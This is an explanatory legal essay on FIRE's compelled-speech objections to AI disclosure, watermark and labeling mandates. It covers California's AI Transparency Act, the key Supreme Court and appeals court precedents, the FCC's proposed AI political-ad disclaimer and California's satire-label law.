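# FIRE's compelled-speech objections to AI disclosure, labeling and watermark mandates

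## What do AI disclosure laws require, and what does FIRE object to?

AI disclosure laws require someone to reveal that an AI system produced a picture or recording, or is replying in a conversation. Some laws require a label that viewers can see, and others require a marker that only software can read. US state legislators took up these bills as generative AI (software that makes text, images, audio or video on request) became able to imitate real people and events cheaply. Supporters hope disclosure will reduce the harm from scams, sexual deepfakes and election hoaxes.

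The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that many of these laws violate the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. FIRE, a nonpartisan nonprofit in Philadelphia, began in 1999 by defending students and professors and expanded its work beyond campuses in 2022.

FIRE's argument starts from the premise that AI is a tool for expression. In a statement at the opening of that year's legislative sessions, FIRE (2025) compared AI to the printing press, the camera and the internet. FIRE has written that a chatbot's answers are protected because the developer who designed it and the user who prompted it have rights, not because the machine does. If a person who makes a lawful picture with AI is speaking, then a law that requires them to label it imposes compelled speech, which is speech that the government requires someone to make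 or carry. FIRE limits this objection to lawful content and accepts that laws against fraud, forgery and defamation apply whatever tool the offender used.

### The right against compelled speech

In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, FIRE's legislative counsel, Coleman (2026), cites *Wooley v. Maynard*, a 1977 Supreme Court decision, for the right against compelled speech. New Hampshire printed the motto "Live Free or Die" on its license plates and made it an offense to cover the words. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness who found the motto repugnant to his beliefs, covered them anyway and spent 15 days in jail. The Court held that the state could not make him use his own car to spread an ideological message, reasoning that the freedom to speak includes the freedom to stay silent.

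Maynard, though, objected to the motto on his license plate, not to the letters and numbers, which the Court thought sufficient for identifying cars. A hidden marker that gives a program's name and a date looks more like the plate number than the motto. FIRE rejects this distinction. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* says government-compelled speech is generally anathema to the First Amendment, "whether that speech is an opinion, or fact, or even just metadata". Other critics of compelled speech choose mandates that are easier to challenge. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) objects to California's mandatory warnings on social media because they convey the government's subjective view of the platforms' dangers. Most AI labels do not convey a subjective view.

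A law that compels speech can still be constitutional if the state can justify it, and the outcome depends heavily on which test the court uses. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny requires the law to directly advance a real and substantial interest without burdening much more speech than needed. Courts commonly apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a commercial transaction or, on wider readings, informs one. They can review required factual disclosures in commercial speech even more leniently under the *Zauderer* test of 1985, but in *NIFLA* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to extend that test to notices required of pregnancy centers.

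FIRE accepts the commercial exception, citing the country-of-origin information that federal regulators may require on meat, but it denies that the exception can justify a blanket AI label. A rule covering nearly all AI-made media applies to satire, art and family pictures as well as advertisements, and most of that material does not propose a transaction. FIRE therefore wants something close to strict scrutiny for any government restriction on the expressive use of AI.

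### Who must say what to whom

Visible labels, which California's statute called manifest disclosures, require publishers to tell their audience that AI produced the content. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, and according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) the industry complained of "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". New York lawmakers want news organizations to label AI-generated content, a plan that R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) calls unworkable and constitutionally suspect. The two labels could have the same wording, but the advertiser would be defending commercial speech, while the newspaper would be defending speech with full protection.

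Political-ad disclaimers are visible labels aimed at voters. Campaigns, committees or broadcasters must provide them, and they apply to political speech, which courts protect most strongly. FIRE opposed one such disclaimer in a comment to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting.

Viewers do not ordinarily notice latent disclosures, which the developer of an AI system writes into a file for software to read. *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the two main methods. Metadata is a structured set of descriptors attached to a file, such as the time of a photograph and the camera that took it. A watermark is a marker inside the content itself, and it may be visible or invisible. Both can carry provenance data, which records where digital content came from and how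 it was modified. According to the analysis, a screenshot or a compression program can strip a watermark, and a prankster can run a genuine photograph through an AI system so that it is falsely marked as synthetic.

Latent disclosures also make it less clear who is speaking. The law requires the developer to include the message, but a user may regard the picture that contains it as their own work. FIRE has testified against one such bill, Washington's HB 1170.

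Chatbot notices are disclosures that operators of conversational AI systems make to their users. California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a clear notice when a reasonable person would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills introduced in the states in 2026. FIRE objects mostly to the breadth of notice requirements. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), it objects to "blanket warning requirements" that reach ordinary, low-risk exchanges in which nobody needs a warning. That objection leaves some room for a notice required only when there is a real chance of confusion, though FIRE does not endorse one in that piece.

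### California's AI Transparency Act

California's statute is the most detailed of the provenance mandates discussed here, and the legislature has already rewritten it twice. State senator Josh Becker introduced it as SB 942 in January 2024. The committee's analysis described the bill as the first of three steps, which were to label all AI-made content as artificial, label camera recordings as real, and make large platforms show the labels. Technology and business associations, including TechNet, NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. The governor approved it on September 19, 2024, according to the chaptered text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024).

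The duties fell on a "covered provider", defined in California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB942* (2024) as anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. Such a provider had to do three things:

- offer a free tool with which anyone could check whether the provider's system had created or altered a given image, video or audio clip;
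- give users the option of a visible label on their content;
- put a latent disclosure into the content its system created, whether or not the user wanted one.

A user could therefore decline the visible label but had no say over the hidden one.

The second bill, AB 853, became law on October 13, 2025. It delayed the start of the Act from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and extended it to new parties. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute (BillSponsor, *California Assembly Bill 853*) and show it to users (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). Makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer users a latent disclosure on devices first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028. AB 853 also placed duties on websites that host AI models for download.

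The Act took effect on August 2, 2026. SB 1000, enacted on September 30 with immediate effect, removed the one-million-user threshold, so the maker of any generative AI system open to the California public is now a covered provider. It also narrowed an exemption. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act used to exempt services that provide exclusively their own video games, television, films, streaming or interactive experiences, but now exempts only those that provide exclusively their own video games.

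SB 1000 also deleted the optional visible label but kept the hidden disclosure. The staff analysis of the new bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), reports sponsor Becker's argument that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. FIRE had made almost the same point in February 2025, when it warned that mandatory disclosures would taint honest users of AI and lend credibility to unlabeled fakes, but FIRE would drop the mandate itself. One supporter of the bill, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, objected to the deletion, arguing that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

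Under the current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the latent disclosure must convey the following, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

- the name of the covered provider;
- the name and version information of the AI system;
- the time and date of the content's creation or alteration;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created or altered the content;
- from January 1, 2029, whether the system's primary design purpose is to serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

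The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and it must work with the provider's checking tool and with recognized industry standards. The entire duty applies only to the extent that it is technically feasible. It covers images, video, audio and combinations of them, but not text. According to the 2024 analysis, text was excluded because embedding disclosures in it was not yet feasible at scale. Minor edits such as cropping, resizing and color changes do not require a disclosure.

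The list does not include the user's name, and the checking tool must not reveal a person's information found in a file unless that person expressly consents. This weakens the possible objection that the Act strips speakers of anonymity, although the statute does not define the "unique identifier". The item about assistive technology is harder to defend against that objection. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told the committee that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools, and that labeling their words could misdescribe human speech as synthetic and expose a disability. The legislature exempted assistive systems until 2029. After that, the required marker will identify the tool as assistive, which comes close to the exposure the group feared.

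The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider out of compliance for thirty days would owe at least $150,000. The state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel may sue, and recovers legal fees if the suit succeeds. A provider that falsely presents a system as assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 a day until the end of 2028.

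By June 2026 the committee had no opposition to SB 1000 on file. TechNet, which had opposed the original bill, now offered support if the legislature amended it further, and praised the preference for latent disclosures over visible labels.

### How FIRE's position has developed

In a statement in early 2025, FIRE said that proposals to require watermarks on AI artwork or disclaimers on AI content "violate the First Amendment by compelling speech". The statement was brief and unqualified, and it did not discuss commercial speech or say which test a court should apply to a label.

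Coleman's review of state bills that February gave the reasoning and narrowed the claim from all such proposals to "many" of them. He relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to post and report information about their content moderation. He set out the exceptions described above and did not object to voluntary disclosure. He mainly objected that the general disclosure bills in Washington, Massachusetts, New York and Texas addressed no specific problem. They applied to AI-made content whatever it depicted, so a court would have no particular state interest to weigh against the burden.

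In 2026 FIRE extended the argument to chatbots, with stronger rhetoric but narrower legal claims. Its statement for the new session warned that labels turn developers and users into "government mouthpieces for views they may not hold", a description that fits a required slogan better than a required time stamp. Coleman's Kentucky testimony of January 12 was more careful. It listed mandatory "labels, watermarks, warnings, or messages" among the rules that face substantial constitutional risk, and it asked for targeted revisions to a 2025 Kentucky AI law instead of repeal. The accompanying slides, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), stated only that "subjective, editorial, or overly burdensome disclosures are often held unconstitutional". The Kentucky documents were meant for legislators, not FIRE's own readers, and they don't withdraw the earlier position, but the slides state a narrower rule.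 A company's name and a version number are hardly subjective or editorial, so an opponent of California's Act who relied on that wording would have to prove that compliance is too burdensome.

FIRE appears to have published no statement on SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, although it follows California legislation. FIRE's *Veto Request* (2025) urged the governor to reject SB 771, a bill on social media companies' liability for users' posts, and FIRE condemned the state's requirement that political satire carry a label. Any FIRE argument that the Act compels speech must therefore be inferred from its other statements, chiefly its remark about metadata and its opposition to Washington's bill, which also combined a latent disclosure with a detection tool. FIRE's complaint that such laws address no particular problem applies less easily here, since SB 1000 opens with findings about fraud, extortion,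 election integrity and public health misinformation. FIRE could reply that the duty also covers AI-made content that poses none of these risks, such as a birthday card.

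## When may the government require a speaker to state facts?

The government has the most freedom to require facts from people who are selling something. In the leading case, Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, placed newspaper advertisements in 1982 offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisements promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that those clients might still owe court costs. Ohio reprimanded him partly for that omission.

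In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand. Ordinary readers, it reasoned, might not know the difference between fees and costs. It added that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a particular fact. A required disclosure passes the *Zauderer* test if it meets four conditions:

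- it belongs to commercial speech and concerns the terms on which the speaker offers a product or service;
- it is purely factual and uncontroversial;
- it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception of consumers;
- it is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

Courts have upheld many ordinary labels. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, listed several it had upheld, including calorie counts on chain-restaurant menus, mercury notices on light bulbs and disclaimers on simulated financial data. The restaurants had complained that posting calories alone implied that calories matter more than other nutrients. The court replied that they were free to post the other nutrients too. A court might give the same answer to an advertiser who complains that the words "AI-generated" make an honest picture look fake,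 since the advertiser could add an explanation.

### How *NIFLA* narrowed the test

*NIFLA* (2018) concerned a California law on pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion, with a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, on site and in their advertising, that they were not licensed medical facilities.

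The Supreme Court ruled against both notices, five to four. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed centers' notice because the notice described services available elsewhere, not the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* covered the unlicensed centers' notice, because that notice would have failed anyway. California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and the burden was heavy. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement, in as many as 13 languages in some places.

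After *NIFLA*, a required notice must concern what the speaker offers, and the state needs evidence of a real problem. Showing that the notice is true is not enough. The Court also rejected some appeals courts' view that speech by professionals gets less protection as a class. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

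The Court did not settle what makes a fact controversial. Everyone agreed that California's programs existed, so the notice was controversial because of its topic. If a disputed topic is enough, opponents of AI labels can cite the bitter arguments over AI in art and journalism. The Second Circuit read the condition more narrowly in a 2025 case about a notice of employees' reproductive-health rights, holding that a law's existence and contents are not controversial merely because people dispute the policy behind it. On that reading, whether AI made a picture would usually be an uncontroversial fact.

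### Why a true statement can still be a burden

FIRE's best authority on compelled facts is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what percentage of their recent collections had reached charities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, even though the figure was true and many donors would have wanted it. The Court held that compelled facts burden protected speech just as compelled opinions do, because requiring a speaker to add a statement changes the message. A fundraiser who must open with an unflattering percentage may lose the listener before explaining the cause.

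The Court also refused to treat the figure as separate commercial speech. Even if the fundraiser's pay was a commercial matter, the disclosure was "inextricably intertwined" with a charitable appeal, which has full protection. North Carolina had other options, such as publishing the financial reports itself and prosecuting fraud.

This reasoning supports FIRE's view that a law can compel speech even when it requires only a fact, but it does not establish that every factual requirement is unconstitutional. The *Riley* majority wrote in a footnote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, although Justice Scalia declined to join it. A brief notice that a chatbot is a machine resembles a brief notice that a caller is a paid fundraiser, because both identify who or what is addressing the listener without arguing against the message.

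### FIRE's argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta*

FIRE made its fullest argument about *Zauderer* in a case about social media, not AI. California's AB 587 required large platforms to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Each platform had to state whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category. Penalties were up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued, but a district court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

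FIRE supported X's appeal with an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression*, Corn-Revere and House (2024) argued that *Zauderer* did not apply because the reports were not commercial speech. They argued that a platform's moderation rules express editorial judgments about the kind of community it wants. The rules do not propose a sale, and a profit motive does not make them commercial. The district court had reasoned that the information might help consumers decide whether to use the platform. Corn-Revere and House answered that the Supreme Court had rejected the same reasoning in *Riley*, where donors might also have found the fundraisers' percentages useful.

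They then argued that the law would fail even under *Zauderer*. Deciding what counts as hate speech takes judgment, so a report on it is not purely factual. They compared the reports to Illinois's "18" stickers for sexually explicit video games and Texas's ratings for schoolbooks, both of which appeals courts had rejected because sellers had to make subjective assessments. They also argued that the reports were unduly burdensome because X handled about 221 billion posts a year and the prospect of investigation would chill its editorial decisions.

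In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (FindLaw), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for X in September 2024. It found that the law's provisions on content categories probably compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. The court questioned California's description of the law as a transparency measure, because the required reports would have disclosed a company's views on contested political subjects. It suggested a narrower law requiring a company to say whether it moderated certain categories without having to define them, but did not promise that such a law would be upheld.

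The court therefore agreed with FIRE that the reports were not commercial speech, so it did not need to decide whether they would fail *Zauderer*. It did not adopt FIRE's lead argument, that California's real purpose was to pressure platforms into removing lawful posts, and held that the officials' motives played no part in its analysis. It left open whether California could require platforms to report the text of their terms of service, which it thought might be commercial speech. The ruling was preliminary, but in a February 2025 settlement California agreed that the disputed provisions violated the First Amendment and promised not to enforce them.

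FIRE's brief gives opponents of AI labels more help in arguing that the labeled speech isn't commercial than in arguing that the labels aren't factual. A family picture does not become an advertisement because viewers want to know how someone made it. But whether a program generated an image is usually a matter of record, and Corn-Revere and House contrasted AB 587 with calorie counts, which they treated as purely factual. An AI label would resemble the "18" sticker only where someone had to judge how much editing makes a photograph "AI-generated". Labeling is also a much smaller burden than sorting billions of posts, although the size of the label matters. The Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warning on soda advertisements because the warning had to fill a fifth of the advertisement.

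### FIRE's own case in New York

New York's courts have been less receptive. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket and broadcast the attack online. The state legislature responded with a law requiring social media networks to give users a way to report "hateful conduct" and to publish a policy for responding to those reports. The law defined hateful conduct as using a network to vilify, humiliate or incite violence against a group because of race, religion, sex or similar characteristics. The Constitution protects much speech that vilifies or humiliates.

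FIRE sued on behalf of Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a legal blog, and the video platforms Rumble and Locals. FIRE says on its case page, *Volokh v. James*, that the law forces platforms to speak on a subject the state chose and from the state's perspective. A district judge agreed in February 2023 and blocked the law.

In August 2025 the Second Circuit held that the outcome depended on what the law required. Under the reading the court called most natural, a platform's policy had to address the state's category of hateful conduct. In that case *Zauderer* would not apply, and the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny. But if a platform only had to publish its moderation policy, whatever that policy was, the requirement would survive under *Zauderer*. The court reasoned that even if a policy is controversial, it is a plain fact that the platform has it. The disclosure would also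 describe the speaker's own service, unlike the notice in *NIFLA*.

The court also took a broad view of what counts as preventing deception. It considered it enough that a published policy would help people choose a platform knowing its terms, and did not require proof that any platform had lied to its users. A state could use this reasoning for AI and argue that a company deceives its customers by leaving out something they would want to know.

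Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He would have kept the law blocked and called it "about as constitutional as dukedoms". He warned that even the neutral version would let the attorney general seek fines from a platform that did not follow its published policy. He also thought the majority's discussion of *Zauderer* was not binding, because the court had sent questions about the law's meaning to New York's highest court without deciding the appeal. The majority replied that its reasoning was a necessary part of the ruling.

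New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted the narrow reading on June 23, 2026, by four votes to three. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026) explains that a platform can comply with a button for complaints of any kind and a published policy of removing nothing. The platform need not mention hateful conduct or reply to anyone who reports it. The dissenters objected that this interpretation read hateful conduct out of the Hateful Conduct Law. The majority said it was applying "our ordinary canons of statutory construction" (quoted in Freeman, 2026, *Plaintiff Social Media Platforms Brought Suit in Federal Court*) and did not present its reading as a way to save the law.

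The case then went back to the Second Circuit, which ordered further briefs and appears not to have ruled since. Mann and Polster expect the court to lift the injunction. If it does, FIRE's clients will have lost their bid to block the law but escaped the duty they most objected to, which was adopting the state's category.

A later federal ruling went further against FIRE's position. New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they define hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, much as AB 587 did. Judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to it on August 26, 2026, as Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (2026) reported. He reasoned that businesses always use judgment in deciding what to offer, but that a truthful description of the offering is still factual. Reason's *Elon Musk's X loses First Amendment challenge*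 (2026) quotes his example that Burger King chooses to sell higher-calorie food than Sweetgreen, a salad chain, yet its calorie counts remain "purely factual".

That decision is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's. It is also in tension with the Second Circuit's opinion in *Volokh*, which cited the California ruling with approval when it explained why a platform should not have to address the state's category. A district court's decision does not bind other courts, so for now the Ninth Circuit's ruling carries more weight.

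The New York decisions mainly help states that regulate how AI companies describe their own services. A chatbot operator that must tell customers they are talking to software is much like a platform that must publish its policy. Someone who posts an AI-made picture is not offering a service, and neither decision suggests that *Zauderer* would apply to that person.

### What FIRE concedes

FIRE accepts voluntary labels. It also accepts required factual disclosures in commercial speech that prevent deception, and gives origin labels on meat as its example. It accepts liability for fraud, defamation and appropriating a person's likeness.

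Because FIRE accepts liability for deception, it can also offer that liability as a less restrictive alternative under strict scrutiny. Relying on *Riley*, it can argue that a state should punish the person who deceives someone with a fake recording before it requires every AI user to attach a label.

The meat example is harder for FIRE. In 2013 the US Department of Agriculture required labels stating where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and the meat industry challenged the rule. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld it, even though the government did not claim that unlabeled meat deceived anyone. The court relied on the long history of origin labels, shoppers' wish to choose American products and the information's usefulness during an outbreak of food-borne illness.

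Corn-Revere and House cited that decision in their 2024 brief as an instance of "mission creep", meaning that lower courts had stretched *Zauderer* beyond its original purpose of preventing deception. A year later, FIRE used the same kind of label as an example of a permissible disclosure. The two statements are compatible if FIRE was only describing what courts currently allow. If it was endorsing the meat label, it has accepted that a state may sometimes require a speaker to disclose a fact simply because buyers want it, and FIRE would then find it harder to oppose AI labels in advertising.

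### Three labels compared

California's September 2026 law on AI-generated performers falls between the meat label FIRE accepts and the political satire label it condemns. The table's last row separates what FIRE has said from what follows from its reasoning.

| | Origin label on meat | Product ad with an AI-generated actor | AI-made political parody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of speech | Commercial | Commercial | Political |
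| Required fact | Where the animal came from | That the performer is not a real person | That AI made the video |
| Likely test | *Zauderer* | *Zauderer*, though an advertiser could contest it | Strict scrutiny |
| FIRE's position | Stated: permissible | Inferred: permissible where the actor could mislead buyers | Stated: unconstitutional |

The advertisement is the closest case. A skin-cream company might show an AI-generated woman who says the cream cleared her acne. Neither the woman nor her recovery is real, so a label would correct a false impression that might sell the cream. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in 1965, before it gave advertising First Amendment protection. Colgate-Palmolive had shown its shaving cream softening apparent sandpaper that was actually plexiglass sprinkled with sand. The Court held that using an undisclosed mock-up as proof of a claim is deceptive.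 FIRE's concession seems to cover a label on the skin-cream testimonial.

Suppose the same AI-generated woman only walks along a beach holding the jar. Viewers already know that actors in advertisements are performing, and it's unclear what they would wrongly believe about the cream. The advertiser could also argue that the disclosure in *Zauderer* concerned the terms of the lawyer's service, while this label concerns how the company made its advertisement. The Second Circuit gave such objections some support in 1996, when it blocked Vermont's labeling requirement for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. It held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify requiring even an accurate label.

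California could reply that the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in the state, accepts reasons other than preventing deception. Corn-Revere and House acknowledged this in their brief but objected to it. Requiring a label on the beach advertisement would probably fail FIRE's version of the test, but California has a reasonable chance of defending the requirement under the Ninth Circuit's version.

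The parody is an easier case. A video that makes a senator appear to say absurd things does not propose a sale, even if its maker earns money from it, so the state cannot rely on *Zauderer*. A label announcing that the video is fake also interferes with the joke, much as disclosing percentages interfered with the fundraisers' appeal. A federal judge considered California's labeling requirement for such satire in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The senator could still sue for defamation, a remedy FIRE accepts, if reasonable viewers took the invented words as fact and the suit met the other requirements for defamation.

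## Why does FIRE oppose AI disclaimers on political ads?

In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that television and radio stations disclose the use of AI in political ads. A station would have asked each advertiser whether its ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have told its audience that the ad "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". The rule would have covered candidates' ads and ads about political issues, and the FCC considered extending it to cable and satellite operators. The agency argued that the announcement would help voters judge how much to rely on an ad.

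FIRE filed its objections on September 19, 2024. *Comments of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2024) is its fullest treatment of AI labels on political speech.

The FCC did not adopt the rule before that year's election. Brendan Carr, one of two commissioners who dissented from the proposal, became chairman in January 2025, and the agency appears not to have pursued it since. The Federal Election Commission, which regulates federal campaign ads, also declined to write an AI rule. It said that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a rival campaign applies regardless of the technology used. No court reviewed the FCC's label, but FIRE's objections are also relevant to state laws that require similar labels.

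### Which test applies to a political ad

FIRE argued that Congress never gave the FCC power to write the rule, then objected on First Amendment grounds. The rule applied only to political ads. A law that singles out a topic is content-based, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to it. FIRE added that the *Zauderer* test could not justify the rule, because a political ad is not commercial speech, and that under *Riley* requiring someone to state a fact still compels speech.

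The FCC had proposed a far easier test, "heightened rational basis", a phrase it took from a case about whether people who had run pirate radio stations could get broadcasting licenses. FIRE replied that the case concerned applicants' past conduct, while the new rule told stations what to say.

FIRE had more difficulty with the special treatment of broadcasting. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court let the government regulate broadcasters more heavily than newspapers because radio frequencies were scarce. In 1984 it explained that a content rule for broadcasters must be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest, which is closer to intermediate scrutiny than to strict scrutiny. FIRE argued that cable and the internet had ended the scarcity, and noted that the FCC had said much the same in 1985. But the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, and a court might well have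 applied the 1984 test, so FIRE also argued that the rule would fail both that test and strict scrutiny.

### Why FIRE thought the label would not work

FIRE first objected that the FCC's evidence of harm was conjecture. The agency's two paragraphs on AI in political advertising listed benefits as well as the potential for deception, and FIRE argued that this potential was not enough.

That objection was fair given the FCC's thin record, but it is weaker against a state that has collected examples. FIRE's own comment cited a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, using it to show that the press quickly exposes such tricks. A federal judge later used the same robocall as evidence that California had a compelling interest in regulating election deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings of people. The FCC's rule would not have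 covered the robocall, however, because it was a telephone call.

FIRE also objected that honest and dishonest uses of AI would carry the same disclaimer. A campaign might use AI to clean up a recording or translate a candidate's speech into another language. Representative Jennifer Wexton, who had lost much of her natural voice to a progressive disease, addressed the House in July 2024 using an AI version of it. A candidate in her position would have had to attach the same disclaimer as a campaign that invented a rival's confession. FIRE called the disclaimer a "scarlet letter" and predicted that viewers would take it as an admission that the ad was false, because the public associates AI in politics with deepfakes.

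FIRE overstated the reach of the FCC's proposed rule when it said that a campaign would need the label just for using AI to brainstorm. The proposal defined AI-generated content as machine-generated images, audio or video depicting people or events, which would not include a slogan suggested by a chatbot. But the definition did cover harmless synthetic voices and pictures. FIRE gave the example of a 2023 Republican ad that criticized immigration policy with AI images of national parks filled with migrants' tents, a scene that would not have needed a label if an artist had drawn it.

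The rule also did not cover most places where deepfakes circulate, because it did not apply to social media, where anyone can post a video without buying an ad. FIRE compared the rule to a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1995 partly because wine and spirits did not face the same ban.

Extending the FCC's label to the internet would not satisfy FIRE, because the requirement would then burden far more harmless speech. To answer both objections, a legislature would have to cover more media but fewer uses, for instance by requiring a label only when an ad realistically depicts a candidate saying something they never said. California tried a similar approach in 2024, with the results described below.

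Finally, FIRE warned that campaigns would use complaints against their opponents. It cited a case over an Ohio law against false campaign statements, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2016. The Supreme Court had observed earlier in that case that a complainant could force an opponent to hire lawyers and answer questions in the last days before a vote, even if the complaint later failed. FIRE admitted that the FCC's procedure might differ from Ohio's, but it worried that small campaigns, which gain most from cheap AI production, would avoid the technology because they could not afford an investigation.

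Federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' ads, so FIRE also asked what a station should do if a candidate refused to say whether an ad used AI.

### Should the duty fall on the sponsor?

As a fallback, FIRE argued that if the Constitution allows any AI disclosure requirement for political ads, the duty should fall on the sponsor rather than the company that runs the ad. FIRE did not say that it would accept a rule for sponsors.

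The argument came from *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites to publish details of the political ads they carried and to keep records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled for them. It held that the law burdened neutral platforms when Maryland could have regulated the ad buyers instead. A website gains little from any one political ad and may stop accepting them, whereas a campaign has a strong reason to keep advertising. The court also observed that Russia had worked mainly through unpaid posts, which the law did not apply to.

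*McManus* applies only partly to the FCC's proposal because the Fourth Circuit distinguished websites from broadcasters, as FIRE acknowledged in a footnote. It also doesn't support a challenge to a state law that puts the disclosure duty on the campaign.

The main precedent for such a law is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules in that case, which is better known for striking down limits on corporate election spending. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to run television ads for its film attacking Hillary Clinton. Federal law required such ads to identify who was responsible for them, both in speech and in text shown for at least four seconds. The group objected that this used up time in short ads. The Court held that disclaimers may burden speech but do not prevent anyone from speaking, and that voters benefit from knowing who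 is addressing them. It applied "exacting scrutiny", which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny and requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest.

The FCC quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Citizens United* that disclosure restricts speech less than other regulation does. FIRE replied that a rule is not narrowly tailored just because a harsher one is possible, and that the case concerned people who take part in politics, not the media that carry their messages.

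Neither reply would defeat a requirement that campaigns include a short AI notice. FIRE's better argument there is that a sponsor's name identifies who is speaking, which voters routinely use to judge a message, while an AI label only describes how the ad was made. That information is useful mainly when the ad shows something that never happened. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favors stricter campaign rules, has asked Congress to require disclosure when AI has materially altered or falsified election content. That threshold would exclude most of the harmless uses on FIRE's list.

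### California's label for satire

California's AB 2839 is an important test of requiring AI disclaimers on political speech. The dispute began when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's post sharing the video drew over 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. He signed AB 2839 on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day.

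The law mainly banned people from knowingly and with malice distributing a realistic fabrication of a candidate in the 120 days before an election, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Similar bans protected election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satirists were allowed to publish if they stated that the video "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The statement had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Candidates could also publish fabrications of themselves if they labeled them.

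Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of the law two weeks later. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) found that the label would fill the whole frame of Kohls's video. Mendez held that a label of that size was unduly burdensome under strict scrutiny or any less demanding test. But he wrote that label requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster".

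Mendez also left one disclaimer in force. The law required audio-only recordings to carry a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and at two-minute intervals in between. He thought this reasonable on its face, even if it compelled speech.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, DC, defended California's AB 2839 before the final ruling. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), EPIC argued that the challenge was premature because California had never enforced the law and the court would be guessing at its effects. It also argued that the court could not strike down the whole law without weighing its valid uses against its invalid ones. EPIC compared some of the valid uses to long-accepted laws against impersonating officials and exploiting a person's likeness.

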